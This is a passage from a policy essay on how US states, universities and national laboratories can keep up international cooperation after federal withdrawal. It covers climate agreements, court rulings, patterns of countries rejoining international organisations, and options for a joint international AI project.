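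**Funding conditions.** Congress can attach conditions to federal grants if they are clear, related to the grant's purpose and not coercive. It could probably require a state that takes money for disease surveillance to share its data with the CDC. It would have more trouble using highway money to make a state leave a climate coalition. An administration has less authority to add conditions without Congress, but a state may lose months of funding while it challenges them in court. Fear of federal retribution, which Quebec's climate envoy described in Antalya, can also be enough to deter a state from participating.

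**Orders to federal staff.** The federal government can stop its own scientists from travelling to international meetings without filing a lawsuit. NASA did this as an employer before the IPCC's Hangzhou meeting, and no state could have overruled it.

The federal government can also put pressure on a state's foreign partners. Most foreign governments depend on Washington for trade or defence far more than they depend on any state. The administration's threats against countries that backed a carbon price for shipping worked much better than Trump's complaint about Newsom, perhaps because the threats came with specific penalties.

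### The courts in late 2026

The administration's largest victories came in New York. A 2024 state law would have charged fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years to help pay for adapting to climate change, with each company charged in proportion to the worldwide emissions from its products. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes blocked the law on 31 August in a case brought by 22 Republican-led states and industry groups. She wrote that it was "simply beyond the limits of state law", according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026). Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled the same way on 23 September in the Justice Department's own case, according to Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026).

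Both judges relied mainly on the Clean Air Act. New York argued that the act could hardly displace its law when the EPA had just revoked the scientific finding behind federal climate rules. Sannes answered that preemption depends on the statute Congress passed, not on how the EPA uses it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026). Even if the federal government stops regulating emissions, then, federal law can still prevent states from replacing its policy with laws that make companies pay for emissions elsewhere.

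Castel also found that New York had intruded on foreign affairs. The fullest account of this part of his ruling is *Federal Judge Deals Another Blow to New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. By that account, he reasoned that liability for conduct abroad could interfere with national policy, and that leaving the UNFCCC is as much a federal choice as joining it. Shubb had refused to strike down the Quebec link over harm that was only hypothetical, so the two judges seem to have required different amounts of evidence. The laws also differed, since California regulates polluters within its borders and accepts Quebec's allowances from them, while New York would have billed companies for oil burned anywhere in the world.

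| Dispute | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| New York's climate damage law, two cases | Blocked on 31 August and 23 September 2026; New York can appeal |
| Vermont's similar law | Undecided in September 2026 |
| Federal suits against Michigan and Hawaii | Dismissed in spring 2026 |
| Federal suit against Minnesota | Filed on 4 May 2026 |
| California's suit over vehicle waivers | EPA asked the court to reject it in July 2026 |
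| Boulder's suit against oil companies | Supreme Court argument set for 5 October 2026; decision expected in 2027 |

Boulder, Colorado's lawsuit matters most because the oil industry has asked the Supreme Court to rule in it that federal law bars local governments from suing over global emissions. A broad ruling for the industry could end dozens of state and local cases. It would probably not decide whether a governor may sign a memorandum with a foreign government, since Boulder has made no such agreement.

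### Belgium's regions and the case for one voice

Some federations let their regions sign treaties, which the US Constitution forbids states to do. Under Article 167 of Belgium's constitution, its regions and language communities can sign binding treaties on subjects they control at home. In 2005 Flanders signed treaties with the Netherlands on the Scheldt estuary, including the shipping channel to Antwerp. The federal government can object on limited grounds, for example if a treaty would breach Belgium's existing obligations.

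Belgium's regions also have influence over national treaties that affect their powers, because regional parliaments must approve those treaties. Wallonia used this power in 2016 to delay a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada. Belgium needed its regions' approval to join the Paris Agreement, and would presumably have to involve them before leaving. This influence may be more useful for keeping a country in a treaty than a region's power to sign treaties itself. If Belgium did leave, Flanders could not take its place, because only states and bodies like the EU can join the Paris Agreement.

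Wallonia's delay also illustrates what the Justice Department fears. In its 2019 complaint against California, the department called separate state foreign policies "anathema to our system of government" and said they would weaken American negotiators. There is a democratic argument for this position, since voters in all 50 states choose the president but only Californians choose their governor. If a president who campaigned on leaving an agreement can't get the whole country to stop acting on it, voters elsewhere have lost part of what they voted for. The department also accused Minnesota of imposing its policy preferences on the rest of the country, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration moves to block Minnesota climate change lawsuit against oil companies* (2026).

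The states reply that they are using powers they have always had. California may limit pollution from its own power stations whoever is president, and its voters elected people to do so. Fourteen states, led by Oregon, and 13 former diplomats and officials supported California in the Quebec case. The states can also point out that a treaty or an act of Congress overrides a conflicting state law. Until one exists, a president who objects to a state's policy is asking for a power that Congress hasn't given him.

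I find the states' reply convincing for memorandums and for most of what the coalitions do, since nobody outside the state has to obey them. It is weaker for New York's law, which would have charged companies for sales in countries where New Yorkers have no vote. It is also weaker for secret agreements, because neither Congress nor the state's voters can object to what they haven't seen. California and Britain published their agreement the day they signed it, and other states could answer much of the one-voice objection by publishing theirs just as promptly.

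## Whether maintained ties make re-entry easier

Governors who sign agreements abroad and scientists who keep working with old partners often say they are keeping a place for their country until its government returns. This could mean that their ties make a return more likely, make it quicker, or leave the country more capable when it returns. Ties could do any one of these without the others, and each claim needs different evidence.

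Showing that ties make a return more likely would require comparing many withdrawals, some with surviving ties and some without, in countries with similar politics. Studies of whether ties speed up a return should measure the time from the government's decision to return, because no tie can bring back a government that wants to stay out. Capability is easier to observe. Researchers can compare what a country's delegates, scientists and companies achieve in their first years back, such as the share of grants they win, with their record before the exit.

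### How often countries come back

Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University searched news reports and archives for every exit from an international organisation since 1914. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 488 exits up to 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals and the rest suspensions. The count includes only formal organisations with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. *Good to know*, their article for the political science site Good Authority, reports that there have been 534 such organisations and that only 90 have lost a member through withdrawal.

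About half of the countries that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. Almost 80% of suspended countries did, perhaps because most suspension statements set out the conditions for return. Wealth and power seem to make little difference. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) found that economically powerful states returned in 53 of 108 cases, or 49%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since a country that left in 2020 had little time to return before the count ended.

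Countries can take decades to rejoin an organisation they have left. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six. Counting from the announcement of each exit, it was away from the International Labour Organization for 5 years, Interpol for 8, the International Coffee Organization for 12, the International Exhibitions Bureau for 16, UNESCO for 20 and a council for marine research for 52. The median is 14 years, which is longer than a US president can now serve. Indonesia rejoined the International Monetary Fund after 2 years and Poland after 36.

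Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Exit from international organizations* (2025) has a section on returns, but its main tests concern why states withdraw and how withdrawal harms them. In their statistical analysis, states are more likely to leave if their preferences have moved away from the other members' or their power is declining, but populism and nationalism have no systematic effect. For returns, they rely on case studies. Sometimes the organisation reforms and the country rejoins on better terms, which they call "re-negotiated re-entry". In "enlightened re-entry", the organisation stays the same but the country's politics change, as South Africa's did after apartheid. A government may also discover that leaving hurt it more than it expected. They don't appear to have recorded whether universities, companies or local governments stayed involved.

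The 50% rate is also only a rough guide to the cases in the earlier sections. The dataset leaves out the Paris Agreement, and the dataset's definition would exclude IIASA, whose members were not governments, and Horizon Europe, which is a European Union programme.

### The return to Paris in 2021

The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days. Biden took office 77 days after the exit and deposited a new acceptance that day, which started the 30-day waiting period in Article 21. Governors and mayors could not have shortened either period. The other parties had no vote on the US return and set no conditions.

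The ties probably did little to make the return more likely either, because it can be explained by the election of Biden, who had been vice president when the United States first joined. The coalitions may have helped earlier by keeping climate policy prominent enough among Democrats that any Democratic candidate would have promised to rejoin. But strong support for climate policy among Democratic voters would have produced both the coalitions and the promise.

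In April 2021 Biden set a new national target of cutting net emissions by 50–52% from 2005 levels by 2030, replacing the previous target of 26–28% by 2025. The coalitions' work could have helped most with setting this target. Federal officials had access to the Maryland researchers' early estimates for 2030, but that doesn't show they used them to choose the target. The US Climate Alliance's own pledges for 2030 and 2035 match Biden's national targets, so the federal government may have influenced the states to some extent.

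The first Trump administration also stayed in the UNFCCC and participated constructively in its meetings, as Sue Biniaz, a former State Department climate lawyer, and the law professor Jean Galbraith point out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. In 2021 the federal government therefore still had people who knew the current rules and their foreign counterparts. A president who returns to the talks in 2029 will inherit a delegation that stopped attending in 2025.

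Biden's other decisions are a useful comparison because the same government dealt with several exits at once. He retracted the WHO withdrawal notice on the day he rejoined Paris, although no US state had yet joined WHO's outbreak network. Staying in WHO was easier than rejoining an agreement, because the withdrawal had not taken effect. Still, Biden acted as fast on WHO, where there was no large substitute, as on Paris, where there were two national coalitions. He took until 2023 to return to UNESCO, where the United States had a large debt.

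### Leaving UNESCO three times

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, twice and is about to leave again. President Reagan announced the first exit in 1983, complaining of politicised programmes and uncontrolled spending, and it took effect a year later. UNESCO then cut its budget and changed how it hired staff. In 2002 President George W. Bush said that it had reformed, and the United States rejoined in 2003. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that he also wanted international support for the war in Iraq and the campaign against terrorism. A change of government was evidently not enough to bring the United States back, because it had stayed out under the two presidents between Reagan and Bush, one of them a Democrat who served eight years.

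In 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member, and the Obama administration stopped paying US dues. When the Trump administration announced the second US exit in 2017, its stated reasons included the growing arrears, bias against Israel and a lack of reform, according to Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025). The exit took effect in 2018.

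To rejoin UNESCO in 2023, the Biden administration agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears. It also supported programmes on education in Africa, Holocaust remembrance and the safety of journalists. By then China had become UNESCO's largest contributor. The Week's *4 global organizations the US rejoined after Trump pulled the plug* quoted John Bass, a senior State Department official, as saying that the US absence was creating an "opportunity cost" in the competition with China. UNESCO had improved its management and finances, but Palestine was still a member, so the United States returned without resolving the dispute that had stopped its payments.

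Two years later, in July 2025, the State Department announced a third US withdrawal from UNESCO, effective on 31 December 2026, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. The department again cited Palestine's membership, and also objected to what it called a "globalist, ideological agenda for international development". The country's third period of membership will have lasted less than four years.

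No American body seems to have stood in for the government at UNESCO as the governors' alliance did for the Paris Agreement or the American Academy did for IIASA. The United States still returned twice, so a country can return without a prominent substitute. A substitute also wouldn't have removed the main obstacle in 2023, which was the money the US government owed, because donations to UNESCO would not have reduced that debt.

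### Rejoining the UNFCCC without a new Senate vote

A future US president will have to rejoin the UNFCCC before the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the Convention can join the agreement. Rejoining the UNFCCC takes effect 90 days after a country deposits its instrument, and rejoining the Paris Agreement takes another 30 days. If a new president acted on 20 January 2029, the United States could be back in the Convention on 20 April and in the Paris Agreement on 20 May. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes this 120-day schedule.

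American law is less clear on whether the Senate's approval of the UNFCCC survives a withdrawal. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and the Senate approved this one without opposition in 1992.

Biniaz and Galbraith argue that a later president may rejoin the treaty using the permission the Senate gave in its 1992 resolution, unless the Senate repeals that resolution. Like Nevitt and Patel, they point out that the resolution does not limit this permission to one uninterrupted membership. They also list other routes, including a new Senate vote, approval by Congress as a whole, and the president's own constitutional powers.

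Grist reported that other lawyers think the withdrawal cancels the 1992 vote, so a president would again need two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin. They could argue that senators in 1992 could not have judged what the Convention would become over the next 35 years. The best reply is that requiring a new vote would let one president permanently undo a decision that took two-thirds of the Senate to make. Scientific American reported a similar argument, that if one president can leave a treaty without the Senate, a later one should be able to rejoin it the same way.

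If all 100 senators voted on rejoining, 67 would have to agree. The US Climate Alliance has about two dozen members, a few of which may be territories without senators. Its member states' senators could supply at most about 48 votes, so the states most committed to the Paris goals couldn't bring the country back by themselves.

Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty requires the same kind of approval as joining it. Trump would then have needed approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. If Koh is right, it would be strange to treat an improper exit as cancelling the Senate's consent. Most scholars instead accept that presidents can withdraw alone when the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it. But the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026)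 notes that the Supreme Court has never decided the point. In Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties*, Michael Gerrard, who directs Columbia University's climate law centre, called both unilateral exit and unilateral return "unsettled".

The Paris Agreement faces a separate objection because Presidents Obama and Biden each joined it as an executive agreement, which a president can make without the Senate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses them of evading the Constitution's treaty clause in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris*. If a court accepted that view, the Senate's 1992 vote might allow the country to rejoin the Convention but not the Paris Agreement.

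A court would probably avoid deciding whether a president can rejoin the climate treaty under the Senate's 1992 resolution. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, Curtis Bradley of the University of Chicago told E&E News that judges would most likely either treat a challenge to Trump's exit as a political matter or side with him. Nevitt and Patel expect that the same reluctance would protect a president who rejoins. Congress could prevent a president from rejoining this way by passing a law that cancels the 1992 resolution.

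### Why the successful cases can't settle the question

The table compares the main returns, including those to IIASA and Horizon Europe, which did not follow withdrawals in the strict sense.

| Case | Time away | Ties kept | Terms of return | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Paris, 2020–2021 | 107 days | States, cities and companies; US diplomats still in the UNFCCC | 30-day wait | Biden's election |
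| US and UNESCO, 1984–2003 | About 19 years | No prominent substitute | Return after reforms | Bush's need for allies |
| US and UNESCO, 2018–2023 | About 5 years | No prominent substitute | About $619 million in arrears | Biden's election and rivalry with China |
| US funding for IIASA, 1983–1992 | 7 years without full support, 9 until full funding | A private academy held the seat | Project money first, full funding later | End of the Cold War and interest in climate research |
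| US and ITER, 1998–2003 | 4 to 5 years | Federally funded working groups | A negotiated share of the work | A cheaper design |
| Spain and CERN, 1969–1983 | 14 years | Joint work on bubble-chamber film | Full membership and its costs | New governments after Franco |
| Britain and Horizon Europe, 2021–2023 | 3 years | Bridging funds | Paid association | A political settlement with the EU |
| Switzerland and Horizon Europe, 2021–2024 | 4 years | Bridging funds | Paid association | A political settlement with the EU |
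| Soviet bloc and WHO, from 1949–1950 to 1955–1957 | About 6 years | WHO listed them as inactive members | 5% of back dues | Stalin's death |

The figure for WHO's back dues comes from Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*.

All nine cases ended in a return, so they can't show whether ties made a return more likely. Testing that would also require cases of countries that stayed out. British supporters of IIASA couldn't pay for a substitute, and the Royal Society never resumed its membership, which fits the idea that ties help. The two UNESCO returns don't fit that idea. The United States is outside the Paris Agreement again, even though its coalitions have had years to grow.

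A larger sample would not remove the problem of a common cause. Where an organisation has strong political support, people are more likely to build substitutes for membership and to elect a government that rejoins. Comparing countries with and without such ties would then make the ties look useful even if they had no effect.

Suppose that half of all countries without ties eventually return, and that ties raise the rate to 70%. A researcher would need about 93 withdrawals with ties and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The dataset's 387 withdrawals might be enough, but someone would first have to find out which ties survived each one.

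Individual cases can still show whether a tie changed a particular decision. The clearest example is IIASA, where the American Academy's deadline pushed the Bush administration to decide. Fusion scientists, who had stayed well informed about ITER through work in the technical groups, lobbied for the US return along with the Department of Energy. No comparable evidence is known for the Paris Agreement or UNESCO.

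There is better evidence that maintained ties leave a country more capable than that they make re-entry easier. American fusion scientists came back stronger in physics than in engineering, and British scientists who apply for funding alone recovered faster than those who need partners. Other causes contributed, but in both cases people returned strongest in the work they had been able to continue.

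### Whether substitutes make it cheaper to leave

Substitutes could also delay a return. If scientists keep their access and companies keep their contacts, they have less reason to lobby the government to rejoin. The government avoids dues and obligations while others prevent the most visible damage. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that countries sometimes return once the disadvantages of leaving become clear, which suggests that hiding them could keep a country out longer. No study appears to have tested whether substitutes have this effect.

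IIASA supports the argument best, because the government made up its mind only after the American Academy threatened to give up the seat.

Bridging funds could also have reduced the pressure to join, but Britain and Switzerland both wanted to join from the start. British participation fell despite the money, so universities still had good reason to press for a deal.

The Trump administration has sued states over their climate laws and attacked Newsom for signing agreements abroad. If the coalitions were making withdrawal politically easier, it would have had reason to leave them alone. The coalitions also didn't delay Biden's return to the Paris Agreement. They may have made voters less worried about the withdrawal, but that would be hard to detect.

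The UNESCO case is also a problem for the argument. No prominent substitute hid the harm of leaving, yet the United States stayed out for almost two decades. Such harm doesn't lead a government to return if few voters feel it or if they blame someone else for it.

Most substitutes leave the government with reasons to return because they can't recover what it lost by withdrawing. After the United States left ITER, American fusion scientists could still exchange data with its partners, but they had no say in how those partners divided the construction work. Losing that say helped persuade the government to rejoin. Likewise, a governor at a climate conference can't protect federal interests in the negotiations. A substitute is more likely to weaken the government's reasons to return when it takes the government's actual seat, as the American Academy did, because it then keeps the option to return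 open at no cost to the government. A time limit can reduce that risk if the substitute is willing to leave.

### What repeated exits do to trust

Other governments and investors seem to penalise countries that withdraw. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that have withdrawn are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. The direct economic cost is small on average, at least for exits from economic organisations. The finding about Security Council elections doesn't apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat.

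The loss of trust may extend to other agreements. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research showing that members of a treaty later ratify fewer treaties with a country that left it. Even if the old treaty readmits a returning country automatically, that country may need the same partners for new agreements.

These findings describe the effect of withdrawal in general. Writing on the additional effect of a second or third exit by the same country is mostly argument. Nevitt and Patel think that repeated reversals on climate agreements have damaged American credibility and made it harder for other countries to coordinate. Jedd, in *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility*, also worries about credibility but thinks the next administration could reverse the exits. She adds that some organisations may make more progress while the United States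 is away, which would give their members less reason to make concessions to get it back.

Organisations readmit countries that have left more than once. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. UNESCO took the United States back in 2023 after two exits. So distrust is more likely to affect what partners offer a returning country than whether they let it in. They might give its citizens fewer senior posts, for example, or avoid plans that depend on its money for more than four years at a time.

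## States, universities and national laboratories in a joint AI project

Other members of a joint AI project could not count on the United States to stay for more than a presidential term or two, given its record elsewhere. They would want to know in advance which American institutions could keep participating after a withdrawal. No government has left such a project, so the best evidence is what these institutions own today and who can give them orders.

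### State computers beside a frontier data centre

New York's Empire AI is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions with more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), from Governor Kathy Hochul's office. The state's share is up to $340 million, the business journal CNYBJ reported. The consortium's first computer, Alpha, started work in 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation. The second, Beta, came fully online at the University at Buffalo in August 2026. It cost $40 million and has 288 Nvidia Blackwell processors, according to Empire AI. Hochul calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

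Beta is tiny by company standards. Russell Wald of Stanford said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-equipped universities typically have a few hundred advanced processors, while the largest technology companies have hundreds of thousands. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a gigawatt-scale data centre as its benchmark for a current frontier training run. If each processor needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, a gigawatt can run 500,000 of them.

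The difference is easier to see as training time. Recent bills in Congress and Utah would regulate developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If each processor performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, *N* processors reach that threshold in 10²⁶ / (*N* × 10¹⁵) seconds.

| Computer | Processors | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta | 288 | 11 years |
| EFAI, the planned European laboratory | About 11,400 | 100 days |
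| A gigawatt data centre | About 500,000 | 2 days |

These times are rough estimates, because chips differ and large clusters waste some of their capacity. But no plausible correction would let New York train a frontier model on Beta. If the state gave EFAI the whole machine, it would add about 2.5 million processor-hours a year to the 100 million that the European governments are considering. That would be useful for safety research or for training small models. New York's own researchers would object, since more than 300 projects were already waiting for Beta when it opened (UBNow, *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online*, 2026).

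The governor's office expects the building for a larger machine, Gamma, to be complete by the end of 2027. According to Columbia University's *Empire AI*, the full system should be working in the first half of 2028, four years after Hochul announced the programme. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke.

California has not built CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under its September 2025 law SB 53. The law provides for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but these provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said that the legislature had not appropriated any and that the consortium had no members. By August the state's list of required reports, the California Government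 Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing.

California's public universities and colleges have started to connect their own machines. About 20 community college districts and university campuses already share AI computing over the state's research network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), and the community colleges have asked the state for another $21 million. They mostly want to run existing models more cheaply. The University of Utah's new supercomputer, Redtail, cost about $50 million, of which the legislature paid $15 million. It ranks 159th in the world for performance, according to Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026).

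Washington could probably use export controls, the federal rules on who abroad may obtain sensitive technology, to stop a state from lending such a machine to a foreign project. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule is aimed at China, and an allied project would be a less obvious target, but it shows that federal officials already see remote access to chips as something they can regulate.

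Federal grants are the other means of pressure, because a state that wants them has a reason not to annoy the agency that awards them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for regional AI computing hubs that Hochul says it modelled on Empire AI. The San Diego centre with the largest machine on California's shared network will lead the operations centre for the NSF's national AI computing programme, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

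No state is known to have promised a foreign government time on its computers. California's memorandum with Britain mentions AI research but is not binding.

### State AI laws and the attempt to displace them

A state may contribute more through its laws than through the computers it owns. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish transparency reports and creates a channel for them and the public to report serious safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Several leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state. If a joint project agreed on common safety rules and the federal government then withdrew, California could write similar rules into its own law and enforce them against those companies.

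Most state AI laws would be less useful to a joint project. State legislatures enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to an industry group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The state AI laws that have gone to court concern harms within the United States, such as discrimination in Colorado and fake nude images in Minnesota.

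President Trump set out to displace state AI laws in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for grounds to override state rules, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

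In the order, Trump told his advisers that their draft law should not override otherwise lawful state laws on AI computing and data centres, or on what state governments buy and use. The planned preemption therefore excludes the state computing projects Empire AI and CalCompute, but may cover SB 53's safety rules for developers. The exception applies only to the draft law and doesn't limit export controls or grant conditions.

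A year later, the administration has used pressure to change some state laws but has not established that it can override them. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline to publish a list and still had not published one when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared. On 24 April the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

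A White House letter was enough to stop a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the 10²⁶ threshold, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Fiefia has since won a senate seat and told a panel on 1 December that he would bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

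The Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the ban on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, but its case rests on free speech, so even a final ruling may do little to clarify federal power over state AI law.

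Two federal efforts are still under way. In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency lacks that authority. In November the Justice Department announced a wider Super Intelligence Task Force, which absorbs the work of the task force Trump had ordered, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

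Congress could settle the matter but hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The bill now closest to passing is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is close to what SB 53 covers.

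After the Democrats won both houses, Trahan published an outline of a federal bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She hasn't released the full text, Obernolte hasn't signed on, and Trump could veto it. Such a "floor" would suit a joint project well, because California could keep pace with the project's safety rules whatever the federal government did. But a state law that openly carried out a foreign project's decisions would invite the kind of foreign affairs challenge that defeated New York's climate law.

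State officials seem to accept that the federal government should conduct the negotiations. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to protect state AI laws and to pursue international coordination on the pace of AI development (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026), but they did not offer to do the coordinating themselves.

### What the national laboratories have, and who controls it

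Contractors, including universities, run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The State University of New York helps manage Brookhaven on Long Island, and the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley. A state university with its own foreign partners could therefore already be in charge of a national laboratory, which might look like a way around Washington.

The University of California manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on behalf of the Department of Energy, which owns the equipment, pays for most of the research, reviews the university's performance every year and can give the contract to somebody else. The university could join a foreign project as a university, but it could not bring the laboratory's supercomputer with it.

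The laboratories have far more to contribute than any state. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne near Chicago, has more than 60,000 graphics processors, over 200 times as many as Beta, though they are an older type. In October 2025 Argonne and Nvidia announced plans for a machine with 100,000 Blackwell processors, which on the assumptions above would reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. The weapons laboratories also employ people who are legally allowed to know how nuclear weapons work. They can test whether an AI model would help somebody build one, and no university can properly check the model's answers.

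A national laboratory needs federal permission at almost every step of a foreign collaboration. It needs the department's written approval before it takes money from an outside sponsor or signs a cooperative research agreement. Its staff need approval for official travel abroad, and the department restricts their participation in programmes sponsored by foreign governments. Foreign researchers need approval to visit or to use the computers remotely. Since April 2025 Congress has barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories, unless they hold a waiver or are permanent residents of the United States.

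The Genesis Mission ties the laboratories' AI work still more closely to national policy. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one platform. Outside collaborators must pass vetting and comply with classification and export rules. A foreign partner could conceivably take part, but only on terms set by the federal government.

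If the United States left a joint project to build advanced AI by itself, the national laboratories might end up working for the rival US project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and to control it worldwide. Barnett and Scher consider that course unacceptably dangerous. A government that chose it anyway would have an obvious use for the laboratories' computers and security-cleared staff. Federal spending makes the laboratories capable substitutes for the government in a joint project, but it also gives Washington control over them.

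If the withdrawal were less hostile, the Department of Energy could keep paying for the national laboratories' joint work on measuring what AI models can do or making them reliable. It did the same for fusion physics after the United States left ITER. The laboratories would be excellent partners for as long as the department agreed, but the other members should not plan on its support lasting long.

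### Universities and the people they could lend

Universities have less equipment but are freer to collaborate abroad. A private university needs no federal approval to sign a research agreement with most foreign institutions, and export controls generally don't apply to research whose results the researchers intend to publish. That exemption ends if a sponsor restricts publication. An American university could therefore work on open problems with a joint project without a licence, but might need one once the project asked it to keep the results secret.

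Washington can still make participation expensive by withholding grants, and it can also restrict individuals directly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Many of those affected had to choose between their jobs and their nationality. Such a rule would be harder to justify against a project of allied democracies, but it is a precedent for restricting whom citizens may work for in this field.

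University researchers would be most useful as independent evaluators, because they have reason to publish results that a company might prefer to keep quiet. But companies keep the workings of their best models closed to them. Marketplace reported that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had to build its own models from scratch to study how to prevent a model from giving instructions for biological weapons.

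If a joint project released some of its models with open weights, so that anyone could download and run them, American universities could go on testing those models whatever their government's position. Chris Lupo of California Polytechnic State University told CalMatters that researchers who run such models themselves needn't worry that a company will change the model in the middle of an experiment.

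The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest precedent for taking part without the government. Chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, it reviews the published evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 with the backing of some 30 countries and international organisations. The United States did not back it, and Bengio said that its government had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version.

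American academics took part anyway, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who were senior advisers. They served because of their own expertise, so the government could not remove them, and it had not withdrawn from anything either.

The precedent applies only in part to a joint project that trains its own models. A literature review needs people who have read the literature, which is open to anyone, but Americans in such a project would work with material that other members had paid for and might want to protect.

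A university could still lend staff to such a project for a year or two, as it might already do for companies and governments. Secondment would give the project an engineer it might not be able to hire, and the university would gain someone who knew how the project worked. The project would have to pay for the secondment, because one funded by a federal grant could end with the next grant decision.

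### Rules to adopt before anyone leaves

The rules below are the author's proposals. They draw on what happened in other fields, and no AI project is known to have adopted them as a set. All of them would have to be in the founding agreement, because members are unlikely to do favours for a country that has just withdrawn.

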